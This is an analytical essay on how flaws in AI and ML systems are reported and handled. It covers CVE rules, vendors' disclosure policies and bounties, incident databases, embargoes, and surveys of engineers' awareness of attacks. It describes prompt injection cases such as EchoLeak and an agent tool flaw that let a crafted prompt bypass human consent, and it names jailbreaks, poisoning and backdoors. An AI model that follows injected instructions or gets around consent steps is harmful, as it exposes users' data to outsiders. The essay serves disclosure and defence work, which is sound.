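The process fixed Copilot but did much less for the makers of other assistants. Willison, in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, called the flaw an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Gruss thought it might apply to other companies' agents too, because they also mix trusted and untrusted text, and he hoped that publication would alert their makers. But a scanner on the assistant team's servers would not have flagged the flaw, because the team does not run Copilot.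 Someone on the team would have had to read about EchoLeak and recognise that their own tool could have a similar flaw.

### Which product has the flaw

In 2020 the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps researchers and vendors handle flaws, published a note about a weakness with no obvious owner. The note concerned gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a model's parameters in training. According to the note, an attacker can make any classifier trained this way give wrong answers.

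Four researchers at the university then asked, in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, whether such a weakness should have a CVE number. Read literally, the rules probably required one. They called for a single number when nobody can use a technique securely, so one number would have covered nearly every neural network in the world. But no vendor owns gradient descent, and some models never receive input from an attacker. Many organisations also have to fix anything with a CVE number by a deadline, and this weakness had no fix. Several of the researchers and their colleagues at the center preferred to list it as a general type of weakness, but the paper ends without a recommendation.

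They also considered assigning CVE numbers to individual trained models. Their example was a T-shirt with a printed pattern that hides its wearer from two popular object detectors. A downloadable model is more clearly defined than a training method, and defenders can get more specific advice, such as switching to infrared cameras, which a printed shirt is much less likely to fool. Apple had set a possible precedent in 2019, when it fixed a numbered flaw in Face ID by "improving Face ID machine learning models". However, people constantly copy and retrain public models, and it is unclear which copies should share a number. Every known model was also vulnerable to an attacker who understood its defences, so each would have had an open CVE number from the day of its release.

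The CVE Program's current rules took effect on 25 August 2026. They forbid numbering authorities from deciding whether to assign a CVE number based on the type of technology alone, and they list AI and machine learning as examples. A vendor therefore cannot refuse a number just because the flaw is in an AI product. The rules do not name most ML attacks, but the table shows how their general clauses would probably apply.

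| Case | Number? | Relevant rule |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant leaks a customer's files to an outsider | Yes | The flaw harms confidentiality |
| Someone plants a backdoor in a published model | Possibly | Products altered to become malicious may count |
| A doctored message gets past a spam filter | Usually no | Getting around "inherently imperfect detection" should not count |
| A company's private model has a flaw | No | The product was never publicly available |
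| A weakness affects every use of a method | One number, if any | One number applies where no secure use exists |
| A flaw has no fix yet | Yes | Authorities should assign a number with or without a fix |

The third and fourth rows both exclude the filter team, because its spam filter is a private system and the rules don't cover imperfections such as filter evasion. These exclusions make sense for a register of product flaws, but they mean the team will never receive a CVE alert about the attacks most likely to affect it.

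NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and also releases models, argues that CVE numbers should generally go to applications and to the software frameworks that run models, rather than to the models themselves. It regards a model's tendency to memorise data or to misread adversarial inputs as a statistical property that application designers have to allow for. This would spare NVIDIA some entries against its own models, but applications and frameworks are also where engineers can usually act. In August 2026 Amazon published a record for a flaw in Strands Agents Tools, an add-on for AI agents, that let a crafted prompt bypass the human consent step. Although the cause was prompt injection, the entry in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* gives an ordinary software fix, which is to upgrade to version 0.8.5.

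The CVE Program's AI working group formed in August 2024, according to the security company Zafran. The program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* from before its 2025 conference show that the group was still drafting a document on when AI flaws should get CVE numbers.

### Severity, fixes and whom to tell

The Carnegie Mellon researchers tried to score the gradient descent weakness with CVSS and got 10.0, the maximum. CVSS scores are based on a reasonable worst case, and somebody might use gradient descent to train a model that steers a car. The same reasoning would make most flaws in general-purpose models critical, so the scores would be useless for deciding what to fix first. The researchers suspected that the fault was in CVSS, which already had a poor reputation for scoring flaws in medical devices and robots.

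*Securing AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, recommends that disclosures emphasise mitigations over patches, because ML weaknesses seldom have a complete fix. A conventional advisory can consist of little more than a version number and a download link, but advice on a model's weakness has to cover what the model can access and which of its outputs people or programs act on. Both differ from one customer to the next.

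Researchers who find a flaw may also not know whom to tell, because no public list shows which products use which models or training methods, and vendors often treat that information as a trade secret. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) describe an earlier team that found that invisible changes to a text's encoding could fool several companies' language software. The team told the companies but got little response, and most did not fix the flaw at the time. A researcher who breaks the assistant team's email tool would have a similar problem, since the flaw might be in the tool or in the rented model it runs on. Piao and colleagues want application vendors either to forward such reports or to disclose whose model they use.

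### What AI vendors accept

Piao and colleagues also provide the best evidence on how AI companies receive reports. They took 264 vendors from the product lists of the analyst firm Gartner and looked for each one's disclosure policy on its website, on bounty platforms and through web searches. They found no policy for 96 vendors (36%). Of the full sample, 40% ran a bug bounty, about 16% accepted formal reports without paying, and 8% gave only a contact address. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies.

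Companies that build the underlying models did best. Of these, 48% mentioned AI flaws and only 8% had no way to receive reports. Among vendors of data science and machine-learning platforms, 68% had no way to receive reports. Attackers may find those platforms harder to reach than a public chatbot, which would partly excuse their vendors.

The table shows how often policies placed selected flaws in or out of scope.

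| Flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model stealing | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors accept reports most readily when the result is a familiar breach, such as one customer seeing another's files. They also readily accept reports of model stealing, probably because they are the victims. These findings rest on small counts. For example, the 71% acceptance rate for prompt injection comes from 14 mentions, and most of the 264 vendors say nothing on the subject.

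Of the 33 bug bounty programs with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same for them as for other flaws. Nine paid more than they did for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. No program paid more for an AI flaw than its top reward for a flaw in conventional software.

The researchers sorted the vendors into three profiles. They called 46 vendors "proactive". Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, encouraged AI reports and gave detailed guidance. Another 29, such as Amazon and Apple, only added AI products or attacks to existing lists. The other eight, including OpenAI, were also classed as proactive, although they sent AI issues to a separate channel that paid nothing.

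Another 115 vendors were "silent", with policies that never mentioned AI. These vendors may still act on a report. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, had patched a prompt injection flaw although its policy did not cover such flaws. Of the 115 vendors, 49 used a bounty platform, and platforms such as HackerOne have added OWASP's categories to their forms. A researcher can therefore tick "prompt injection" on the form without knowing whether the vendor will consider the report.

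The last 103 were "restrictive", which sounds more hostile than most of them were. Only seven, including Tripadvisor, refused AI reports outright, and the other 96 were the vendors with no channel at all. Many of those are probably young companies that have not got round to it. (The counts do not fit together perfectly, since 46 proactive vendors and seven refusals make 53, more than the 48 that mentioned AI.)

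### Whether policies lag behind attacks

Piao and colleagues checked whether policies kept up with events by comparing them with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and with papers from four security conferences (260 papers according to the abstract, 359 according to the methods section). Researchers published the first model-stealing attack in 2016, and in 2023 Google and Microsoft became the first vendors to explicitly put such attacks in scope. Policies then changed quickly, with about 70% of their mentions of AI dating from 2023 and 2024, compared with 45% of the incidents and 46% of the papers.

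The delay appeared much shorter for attacks on language models, but one piece of evidence for this is doubtful. The paper credits Asana, a project-management software company, with a note on "prompt injection" in March 2020, but elsewhere gives the date as June. Willison did not coin the term until September 2022, so either the note meant something else or the date is wrong. Even without Asana, seven companies revised their AI rules in 2023, within about 15 months of the first public prompt injections.

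The subjects differed as well as the dates. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents and misinformation 15%, yet only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such content. Policies and papers both concentrated on technical attacks. This mismatch is weaker evidence of neglect than it appears, because a chatbot can harm users by insulting them without anyone having attacked it, and a security team may be the wrong group to handle the complaint. Vendors can also fix flaws through internal testing that their policies don't mention. Still, the comparison shows that for years an outside researcher with a working attack on a model usually had no written assurance that the vendor wanted to hear about it.

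The policy data end in August 2025. Since then the greatest pressure on the system has come from AI, which now finds large numbers of flaws in ordinary software. More than 700 people registered for a forum on the subject on 30 July 2026. Participants complained of duplicates, false positives and invented findings, and called the workload hard to sustain, according to notes published by the CVE Program (2026). The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* describes a six-month trial that would let leading AI companies assign numbers to flaws their systems discover, provided that humans validate the findings and the companies notify suppliers before publishing. None of this makes weaknesses in models easier to report, and it may well make them harder to report, because odd model behaviour takes time to reproduce and the same reviewers now have far more reports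 to handle.

### What should be reportable

Vendors have given different reasons for rejecting reports about AI systems. Eight told researchers that the excluded issues had no demonstrable effect on security, and seven told them that the model was behaving as expected. Five, including Meta, objected that they could not reproduce such results consistently. Google pointed out that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all jailbreaks may be impossible. OpenAI argued that weaknesses in a model are "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

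These are good reasons not to pay for every jailbreak, but weaker reasons for refusing the reports altogether. Thousands of people could submit rewordings of one trick, and the vendor would pay repeatedly for the same information. But a vendor can accept a report without paying for it or requesting a CVE number, and a hundred similar reports may reveal a pattern that a single report would not. Piao and colleagues take roughly this position. They recommend a dedicated channel and monitoring of trends, but do not ask vendors to put harmful content in scope. A bounty can also work if it is narrow. Anthropic pays for universal jailbreaks, each of which is worth knowing about because it defeats a model's safeguards across many requests.

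One argument for wider reporting is that it raises awareness. *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, an early working paper from Stanford, said that too many organisations adopting ML were "oblivious" to its weaknesses, and proposed disclosure policies partly to make them notice. A company that invites reports has to assign someone to read them, and that person will learn something about the attacks.

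Outside researchers also need to know that a vendor will not sue them or close their accounts. Many terms of service forbid the tests that reveal a model's flaws. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI describes a review of seven leading generative AI developers, none of which offered outside researchers comprehensive protection. In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outside reports of flaws. Almost a year later, few had kept the promise, according to a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists.

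A safe harbour is a vendor's commitment not to take action against people who test its products in good faith. In the survey of 264 vendors, 67% of the policies that mentioned AI had such a clause, compared with 18% of the others. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would stop prosecuting good-faith security research under the main anti-hacking law, as CyberScoop recounts. But it was unclear whether testing a chatbot for bias or dangerous advice counted as security research.

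In 2026 HackerOne offered its customers a standard safe harbour written for AI. Companies that adopt it agree not to sue researchers over authorised work, to waive some restrictive terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else takes action against them over that work. HackerOne says it aligned the text with recommendations that include *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and colleagues that calls for a robust way for outsiders to disclose flaws in general-purpose AI. However, the protection covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. The assistant team's employer could authorise tests of its email tool, but it could not promise that the owner of the rented model would tolerate them.

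### Incident and flaw databases

Several public databases collect AI failures that the CVE register does not cover. One of them, the AI Incident Database, had 1,130 incidents by the end of 2024. Journalists, researchers and members of the public submit the incidents, and editors review each one. The database therefore depends on someone noticing a harm and thinking it worth reporting. False news stories are designed to attract attention, so they are more likely to be reported than a stolen model, which may leave no trace, or a leak that a company has quietly fixed and has little reason to report.

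The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents that relies on machine-written summaries. Its entry on the Copilot flaw of August 2024 describes a problem identified by researchers but classifies it as a "realized" theft of data. The entry doesn't make clear whether any customer's data was stolen. It also notes that Microsoft did not disclose the details of its fix, so makers of similar products could not copy it.

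The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) comes closer to a register of weaknesses in models. Zafran describes it as a taxonomy of failures at different stages of development. It has less influence on companies than the CVE register, because their scanners and patching deadlines depend on CVE numbers. Engineers have to check AVID themselves.

A weakness may not be covered by any of these reporting systems. If an attack works on many vendors' models but has not yet hurt anyone, there is no incident to record and no single product to assign a vulnerability number to. A research paper may be the only public notice of the weakness.

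### Publishing the details of an attack

Most security researchers give the vendor time to prepare a fix before they publish a flaw. ML researchers have tended to post an attack as soon as the paper is ready, without warning anyone, a practice that *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* calls "zero notification". The paper says the two customs will almost certainly clash, and expresses doubt that academics under pressure to publish quickly will agree to wait. It also warns that if a CVE number looks like a black mark, researchers might stop sharing their models, which would prevent others from studying them.

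Delaying publication is easy to justify when a fix is on its way. Aim stayed silent for five months, which gave Microsoft time to fix a flaw that anyone with an email account could have exploited. Publishing earlier would have shown attackers the method while customers could do little except switch Copilot off.

An embargo usually lasts until a flaw is fixed, but a general weakness may have no fix, which leaves the embargo without a natural end. Secrecy then mainly keeps defenders uninformed. Preamble privately reported such a weakness to OpenAI in 2022. If the companies building on GPT-3 had known about it, they could have limited what their applications were able to do without needing a patch from OpenAI.

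Researchers can resolve much of the dispute by separating the general method from the working attack. Defenders need to know early that text in an email can take control of an assistant, and what to restrict as a result. They rarely need the exact message that gets past one company's filters, which is the part that saves an attacker the most work. Aim's delay did other vendors relatively little harm because Greshake and colleagues had published the general method in 2023. An attack that is new in kind and affects many vendors at once is harder to handle. Warning all of them privately takes months and risks a leak, while a public warning that leaves out the dangerous details may be too vague for an engineer to act on.

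## The view that engineers do not know enough

On this view, companies leave their ML systems undefended mainly because their engineers do not know about the attacks. An engineer who has never heard of data poisoning will not test for it, however careful she is and however much time she has. The other explanations seem to assume this knowledge, because a team has to know about an attack before it can dismiss it as unlikely, ask for money to stop it, or decide that a defence costs too much. The remedy, on this view, is to give engineers better guidance, tools and teaching.

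Supporters of this view can point to ordinary software. In January 2002, half a year after the Code Red worm, Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months and paired its developers with security experts to fix known security bugs. It then turned what it had learned into a standard process, the Security Development Lifecycle. Kumar and colleagues report that Windows Vista had 45% fewer reported vulnerabilities than Windows XP, and that SQL Server 2005 had 91% fewer than SQL Server 2000. Microsoft's programmers probably did learn a lot, but they did so because the company stopped their other work and told them to, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the teaching itself.

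### Interviews at 28 organisations

Supporters of this view most often cite interviews that Kumar and colleagues held for Microsoft at 28 organisations, only five of which reported a working knowledge of attacks on ML. At each organisation, the interviewers spoke to a developer who built models and to the person responsible for securing its computer systems, who was sometimes the same person. These organisations should have known more than most about such attacks, because all had fairly mature ML programmes and had heard of the Security Development Lifecycle. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees, and ten worked in cybersecurity. One security analyst, whose main problems were targeted scam emails and malware, said adversarial ML "looks futuristic".

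Kumar and colleagues give two different counts of the organisations that were unprepared. The count is 22 of 25 in the results section, which leaves out three government bodies that did not answer the question satisfactorily, but 25 of 28 in the introduction. They do not explain the larger number. They may have added the three government bodies to the 22, although those bodies had not said that they lacked anything. The difference hardly matters, since 22/25 is 88% and 25/28 is 89%. Even if all three government bodies were prepared, the share would still be 22/28, or 79%.

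A more important problem is that the paper does not separate organisations that don't know which tools exist from those that have looked and found nothing useful. Only the first group has a knowledge problem. A table lists the 22 organisations as not securing their ML systems, and the text says that they lacked the right tools and were looking for guidance, but the paper doesn't show how many had already looked for tools.

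The interviewers also went through a list of eleven attacks and asked which one would affect each organisation most.

| Attack | Votes |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Model stealing | 6 |
| Model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model's answers) | 4 |
| Backdoors | 4 |
| Membership inference | 3 |
| Adversarial examples | 2 |
| The other five attacks | 0 |

The votes add up to 29, although there were 28 organisations and each could choose only one attack. Most of the voters had no working knowledge of the subject, so the table shows which descriptions alarmed them, not which attacks were most likely to hurt them. For example, nobody chose flaws in the software a model depends on, although 16 organisations built their models with ready-made ML frameworks.

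Some organisations had heard of the attacks but thought someone else had dealt with them. Many security analysts assumed ML frameworks were already secure against them, perhaps because the analysts were used to large companies testing the software they released. Ten organisations rented ML as an online service, and one respondent expected the providers to supply robust algorithms. The assistant team could easily make the same assumption about its rented language model. The model's maker can train it to resist some injected instructions, but the maker doesn't know that the team's tool can search a customer's old mail and send replies.

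Kumar and colleagues proposed examples of secure and insecure ML code, automatic attack tests that run each time a developer changes a program, and a catalogue of attacks built on MITRE's existing one. Engineers now have such a catalogue in ATLAS, and several testing toolkits. Later researchers asked different people different questions, so their results cannot show how much the catalogue and toolkits have helped.

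### How many practitioners had heard of an attack

Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021), in *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed individual practitioners between July and October 2020 with an online questionnaire advertised on LinkedIn, Reddit and other sites. Of the 1,471 people who followed the link, 94 finished. The researchers removed 11 students, which left 83 respondents. Most of them worked in Europe, and 59% had one to three years of professional experience with ML.

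The researchers asked participants about evasion, poisoning, model inversion and impersonation, in which an attacker poses to the model as someone else. They briefly explained each attack so that nobody would tick "unfamiliar" just because they knew it by another name. Even so, 24% of the participants, about 20 people, had never heard of any of the four, though each attack was familiar to more than half.

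Boenisch and colleagues say this agrees with the Microsoft interviews. However, 76% of their participants had heard of at least one attack, while only 18% of the organisations Microsoft interviewed had a working knowledge of the subject. The results are compatible because it is much easier to have heard of poisoning than to know how it works. A figure for "awareness" is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which of these it measures.

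Boenisch and colleagues also gave each participant an awareness score, based on the four attacks and 14 defences. They used factor analysis, which looks for a common cause behind answers that tend to go together, and dropped five of the 18 items that fitted poorly. They then rescaled the scores from 0 for the least aware participant to 1 for the most aware. The median was 0.39, so a typical participant was somewhat closer to the least aware person in the sample than to the most aware. The researchers describe awareness as relatively low, but this scale cannot show that because it only compares participants with each other, and a group of specialists could have the same median.

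The score is more useful for comparing participants. Years of experience with ML had the strongest correlation with awareness, at 0.36, and accounted for roughly 13% of the variation in how participants ranked. People who developed their own models or tools scored higher than people who only applied existing ones, but people with higher degrees scored no better than the rest. Only 30% had learned about ML security at university, while 73% had learned from practice and 67% had taught themselves.

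Sixty-five percent of participants called the security of ML models important or very important, but this opinion had a correlation of only 0.07 with awareness, which could easily be chance. Some participants may have exaggerated their concern because the researchers had told them what the survey was about. Still, the result suggests that a publicity campaign could persuade engineers that ML security matters without teaching them more about it.

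The survey's figure of 24% for practitioners who had heard of none of the attacks in 2020 is probably too low, because unpaid volunteers for a security survey are likely to be more interested in security than their colleagues. However, the comment that gave the paper its title is weaker evidence of ignorance than it seems. The participant had never thought about securing ML systems, "mainly because they are research oriented rather than production oriented systems". If nobody relied on the output of those systems, an attacker had little to gain, and the participant may have been right not to worry.

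Up to half of the participants used each of several general measures, such as access control and data cleaning. Far fewer used defences designed for ML, such as adversarial training, in which developers train a model on adversarial examples with the correct labels. One participant relied on cloud services from Google and Amazon and hoped their default security was enough to protect the models.

### How practitioners picture the attacks

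Bieringer and colleagues tried to find out what practitioners think attacks such as poisoning are, which a questionnaire about familiarity cannot show. They asked 15 practitioners to draw one of their ML projects and mark where an attacker could strike, then described particular attacks and asked how each would work in the participant's own company. The paper dates the interviews to 2019 but says they took place online because of COVID-19, so the year was probably 2020. All the participants worked at companies with fewer than 200 employees, because the two multinationals the researchers approached refused. Nine of the 14 who gave their education had doctorates.

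Even these highly educated people often mistook attacks on a model for ordinary break-ins. One thought membership inference would require logging in to the company's computers, when the attacker only needs to see the model's answers. Another took "backdoor" to mean malicious code in a Python package, which is a real but different danger. Five of the 15 did not mention attacks on ML until the interviewers raised the subject.

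The participants' training did not always match their understanding. One had completed lectures on adversarial ML but said that a poisoner would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure, although poisoned data can arrive through the same channel as other contributors' data. The answer could still have been right for that company if no outsider contributed to its training data. Another participant reported no security training but correctly described model stealing as sending 100,000 images, collecting the results and building a model from them. Two people are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that self-reported knowledge, which most surveys of awareness rely on, can overstate or understate what people understand.

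Eight participants also described something that makes attacks on ML harder, though they did not recognise it as a defence and had often adopted it for another reason. Three had people checking the system's work for purposes unrelated to security. Another sent inputs that the model was unsure about back into the training data to improve the model's accuracy. This partly supports the view that knowledge matters, because an engineer who doesn't know that a manual check also stops poisoning may remove it to save money.

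Researchers were partly responsible for the gap in understanding. Academic papers usually examine a single model, while many participants described a long series of steps, sometimes with several models, inside a larger product. An engineer needs to know whether an attack would still work through all those steps, and she can't learn that from a paper about one image classifier. In 2020, much of the guidance engineers needed did not yet exist.

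The interviews also give this view some support. Six participants felt unsure of their knowledge once the subject came up. Many showed a willingness to learn by asking afterwards about defences against specific attacks, and some said the conversation itself had made them more aware.

### Whether teaching helps

If ignorance is the problem, people who have studied security should behave differently from people who have not. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals whom they had recruited at a Women in Cybersecurity conference and through a university's alumni network. They report that concern about attacks on ML went with security education, security experience and privacy education, and they recommend more training. (They also give the size of the survey by Boenisch and colleagues as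 72, when it was 83.)

The statistics do not support the reported links. Kakkad and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, but left out part of the calculation. Seven of the 12 professionals had studied security. Of these seven, one called security "extremely relevant" to ML and six called it moderately relevant. Of the other five, three called it extremely relevant, one moderately relevant, and one relevant but with no interdependence. There are 792 ways to pick which seven people studied security, and 28 of them produce this table of answers, so its probability is 28/792 ≈ 0.035. Kakkad and colleagues reported a link because this number is below the usual limit of 0.05. But the test also requires adding the probabilities of all other tables that are no more likely than this one. Including those tables raises the number of ways from 28 to 57, and 57/792 ≈ 0.07, which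 is above the limit.

| Background | Figure in the paper | Correct p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Security experience | 0.017 | 0.80 |
| Security education | 0.035 | 0.07 |
| Privacy education | 0.001 | 0.73 |

The figure for privacy education also contains an arithmetic error and should be 0.18 by the paper's own formula. The result for security education comes closest to significance, but in the wrong direction, since people without that education were more likely to choose "extremely relevant". The answers are also not a very good measure of concern about attacks, because someone can think security is relevant to ML in general without worrying about poisoning.

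Even if the calculations had been correct, they would have shown little. The paper reports six tests of this kind. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm and they are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%. The sample is also tiny. Five of the 12 professionals had encountered a security problem in an ML project. Even with a random sample, which this was not, that result would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 72%. The survey therefore cannot show whether security education makes a difference.

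In a second study, Kakkad and colleagues gave 15 students two capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles that reveal a hidden code, or "flag", when solved. The students were security or contest enthusiasts, and 14 had used such puzzles before. In one, they typed sentences into a model that kept retraining on them until it was at least 80% confident on six test cases. In the other, they had to poison a bakery's chatbot so it mistook a particular cookie for something else. They had 15 minutes for each. Twelve solved the retraining puzzle, but nobody managed to poison the chatbot.

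Afterwards, more of the students agreed that contests are a good way to learn about ML, and more thought that ML and security are connected. However, the researchers asked only for opinions and did not test what the students had learned or compare them with students who had spent the half hour reading. Contests may well be good for teaching, but on this evidence beginners would need easier attacks or more time. Contests would also have to reach people, and none of the 12 professionals, who mostly used social media to keep up with the subject, had mentioned them.

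### Executives and security staff in 2026

Two large companies have published much bigger surveys since then. The consulting firm PwC surveyed 3,934 business and technology leaders in 71 countries for its *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (2026) and found that attacks on AI systems are the threat organisations are least prepared to address. Half of the security and technology executives placed such attacks among their top five gaps in preparedness (Markovic, 2026, *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list*).

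The apparent change from the year before is large, and executives probably did become more concerned about attacks on AI. The top threats in PwC's *2026 Global Digital Trust Insights* were attacks on cloud services (33%), attacks on connected products (28%), data breaches at suppliers (27%) and quantum computing (26%). However, PwC reported leaders' top three threats that year and their top five in the newer survey. If the list of threats is the same length, this change raises the average threat's share by two-thirds. It does not explain why attacks on AI moved to first place, since it would have raised the other threats' shares as well, but PwC may also have worded the options differently.

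The publisher O'Reilly got a very different result when it surveyed 209 security professionals in September 2026 for *The State of AI Security* (Loukides, 2026). Only 11% were worried about prompt injection, according to *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* (Markovic, 2026). Data leaks through commercial AI tools were among the main concerns of 49%, and the same share worried about staff trusting unchecked AI output. Loukides, O'Reilly's head of content strategy, considers 11% too low and cites a study in which about 1% of résumés contained hidden text designed to fool an AI.

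The two surveys are compatible. PwC asked executives how well prepared they were, while O'Reilly asked security staff what worried them. A bank's security chief could list attacks on AI as a gap because the bank has no plan for them, while an analyst there worries more about colleagues who paste customer records into a chatbot. PwC's category was also far broader, since "attacks on AI systems" could include poisoning, model stealing and an ordinary break-in at the company that hosts the model, as well as prompt injection.

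O'Reilly's categories overlap, which may have lowered its figure for prompt injection. Someone worried by EchoLeak, in which prompt injection made a commercial AI tool leak data, could have chosen either prompt injection or data leakage. The professionals' greatest worry about AI agents was that they have too many permissions or no obvious owner, and excessive permissions make a successful injection dangerous. Some respondents may therefore have been worried about the risks of prompt injection without choosing it as their answer.

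PwC's questions could also lead respondents to confuse attacks on AI with attacks that use AI. More than half of the leaders who answered a question about "AI-enabled attacks" put adversarial attacks and data poisoning in their top five, along with AI-directed networks of hijacked computers. Adversarial attacks and poisoning target AI, and an attacker may not need AI to carry them out. Spammers, for example, have attacked filters by hand for decades. An executive could choose all three out of fear of criminals using AI, without knowing that the company's own models have weaknesses.

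PwC and O'Reilly both profit from finding a problem. PwC publishes its survey on its American website under cybersecurity consulting, which it sells. O'Reilly sells training. *The State of Security in 2024* urged security professionals to keep training and advertised a free trial of the company's learning platform. In the same survey, 33.9% of more than 1,300 technology professionals reported a shortage of AI security skills, particularly for newer weaknesses such as prompt injection (O'Reilly, 2024). Loukides's claim that too few people worry about prompt injection is also an argument for buying courses. These interests affect which questions a company asks and which answers it puts in a headline, but they do not make the numbers false.

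Neither survey focused on the engineers who build ML systems. PwC surveyed senior managers. O'Reilly's *Security & AI Practitioner Survey*, which appears to be the form used to collect the 2026 figures, screens respondents only by whether cybersecurity is part of their job. A developer on the assistant team might well answer "no" and leave the survey, although nobody has more influence over whether the tool can send email without approval.

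### Whether hearing of an attack is enough

The main objection to the view that engineers do not know enough is that awareness has risen without a matching change in what companies do. Attacks that one analyst called futuristic in 2020 were executives' top concerns by 2026. Zeltser (2026), in *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*, describes a survey of more than 300 security professionals about how their organisations secure AI. They most often used general-purpose security tools and processes they already had, followed by features built in by AI and cloud providers, then controls built in-house, and lastly products made specifically for AI security.

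Boenisch and colleagues had found much the same preference six years earlier, before prompt injection had a name. It isn't necessarily a sign of neglect, because restricting what an email assistant can access is an ordinary security measure that works better against prompt injection than many specialised filters. Vendors of AI security products would also like customers to think that only a new product counts as action. But a tool that scans attachments for malware will not detect a sentence telling the assistant to forward the mailbox, so a company that relies on existing tools has to check what they cover, as Zeltser advises.

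Research on ordinary software gives more direct evidence that knowledge does not guarantee action. Boenisch and colleagues describe studies by Naiakshina and colleagues, who gave programming tasks to computer science students. The students put working code before security, and their use of security measures rose significantly only when the researchers explicitly asked for them. Even students who knew good security practice did not always write secure programs. Another team surveyed around 200 app developers and found that their awareness of privacy did not predict how well their apps protected it. These studies did not examine ML systems in industry, but there is no obvious reason why ML engineers would act on their knowledge more consistently.

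The Microsoft interviews contain a little evidence on the same point. Of the five organisations with a working knowledge, at least two either left their ML systems unsecured or were government bodies that gave no usable answer. This holds even if the three organisations that secured their systems were all among the five, which Kumar and colleagues do not report.

Supporters can reply that shallow awareness is a lack of knowledge. An executive who ranks attacks on AI first but cannot say which of the company's models learn from strangers' data does not know enough to act, and neither does a practitioner who thinks membership inference requires a login. On this view, the publicity since 2020 has taught people the names of the attacks, but they need to be able to trace an attack through their own product. The interviews by Bieringer and colleagues support this, since people with doctorates and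 years of experience often could not do so.

The reply is partly right, but it cannot be refuted if "knowledge" includes everything a team needs before it will act, because every team that fails to act is then ignorant by definition. Supporters can avoid this problem by saying in advance what an engineer should know. For example, she should be able to list who can influence her system's inputs and training data, and explain what each of them could achieve. Researchers could then compare the defences of teams that pass such a test with those of teams that fail. None of these studies made that comparison, so they show that many practitioners know too little, but not how much would change if they knew more.

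There are also reasons to doubt that teaching alone would be enough. Some well-informed teams will conclude that nobody would bother to attack them. Grosse and colleagues examined this possibility by asking practitioners about both their knowledge and their concern. Other teams learn little because their jobs give them no occasion to. Mink and colleagues, cited by Kakkad and colleagues, interviewed 21 participants and found that lack of exposure to the subject and its tools was a key obstacle.

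Better tools could help even where teaching fails. Boenisch and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Jain and Lindqvist in which developers made more privacy-preserving choices when the programming interface steered them that way. Similarly, the standard software for building email assistants could require the user's approval before sending any message, which would protect customers even if the developer had never heard of prompt injection.

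## The view that the attacks rarely matter in practice

Some teams know about attacks on ML systems but ignore them because they don't expect to be attacked. On this view, they are usually right. Many academic attacks need a copy of the model, thousands of trial inputs, or control of a tenth of the training data. Few outsiders have that access, and fewer also have the skill and a motive. Most criminals have easier ways to make money, such as tricking employees into giving up their passwords. Markovic reports that 55% of security professionals in O'Reilly's 2026 survey had encountered AI-generated phishing in the past year.

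Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, point out that attackers act only when the gain exceeds the cost, and that companies pay for a defence only when it costs less than the damage it is likely to prevent. If an attack has a yearly probability p and would cause a loss L, a defence that stops it is worth buying when its yearly cost C is less than pL. Supporters of this view believe that p is tiny for most companies. As an invented example, protecting the filter team's spam filter against poisoning might cost $40,000 a year, and a poisoned filter might cost the company $500,000. The expected yearly loss is $10,000 if the chance of an attack is 2%, which is too low to justify the defence, but $50,000 if the chance is 10%, which is enough to justify it.

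*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to software that watches a network for break-ins. Attackers can't see inside a company's detector, and it isn't designed to answer their queries. Its measurements of network traffic also depend on one another, so an attacker can't freely change just one. Most defences against the academic attacks are expensive and would bring little benefit here. But for evidence about real attackers, the paper relies on earlier work by Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues.

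### "Real attackers don't compute gradients"

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), written by university researchers and staff at companies including Meta and Norton, makes the best-known case for this view. Computing a gradient here means calculating which small change to an input will affect the output most. Thousands of papers use this technique. Several people from industry remarked that "real attackers guess" at a research seminar in July 2022.

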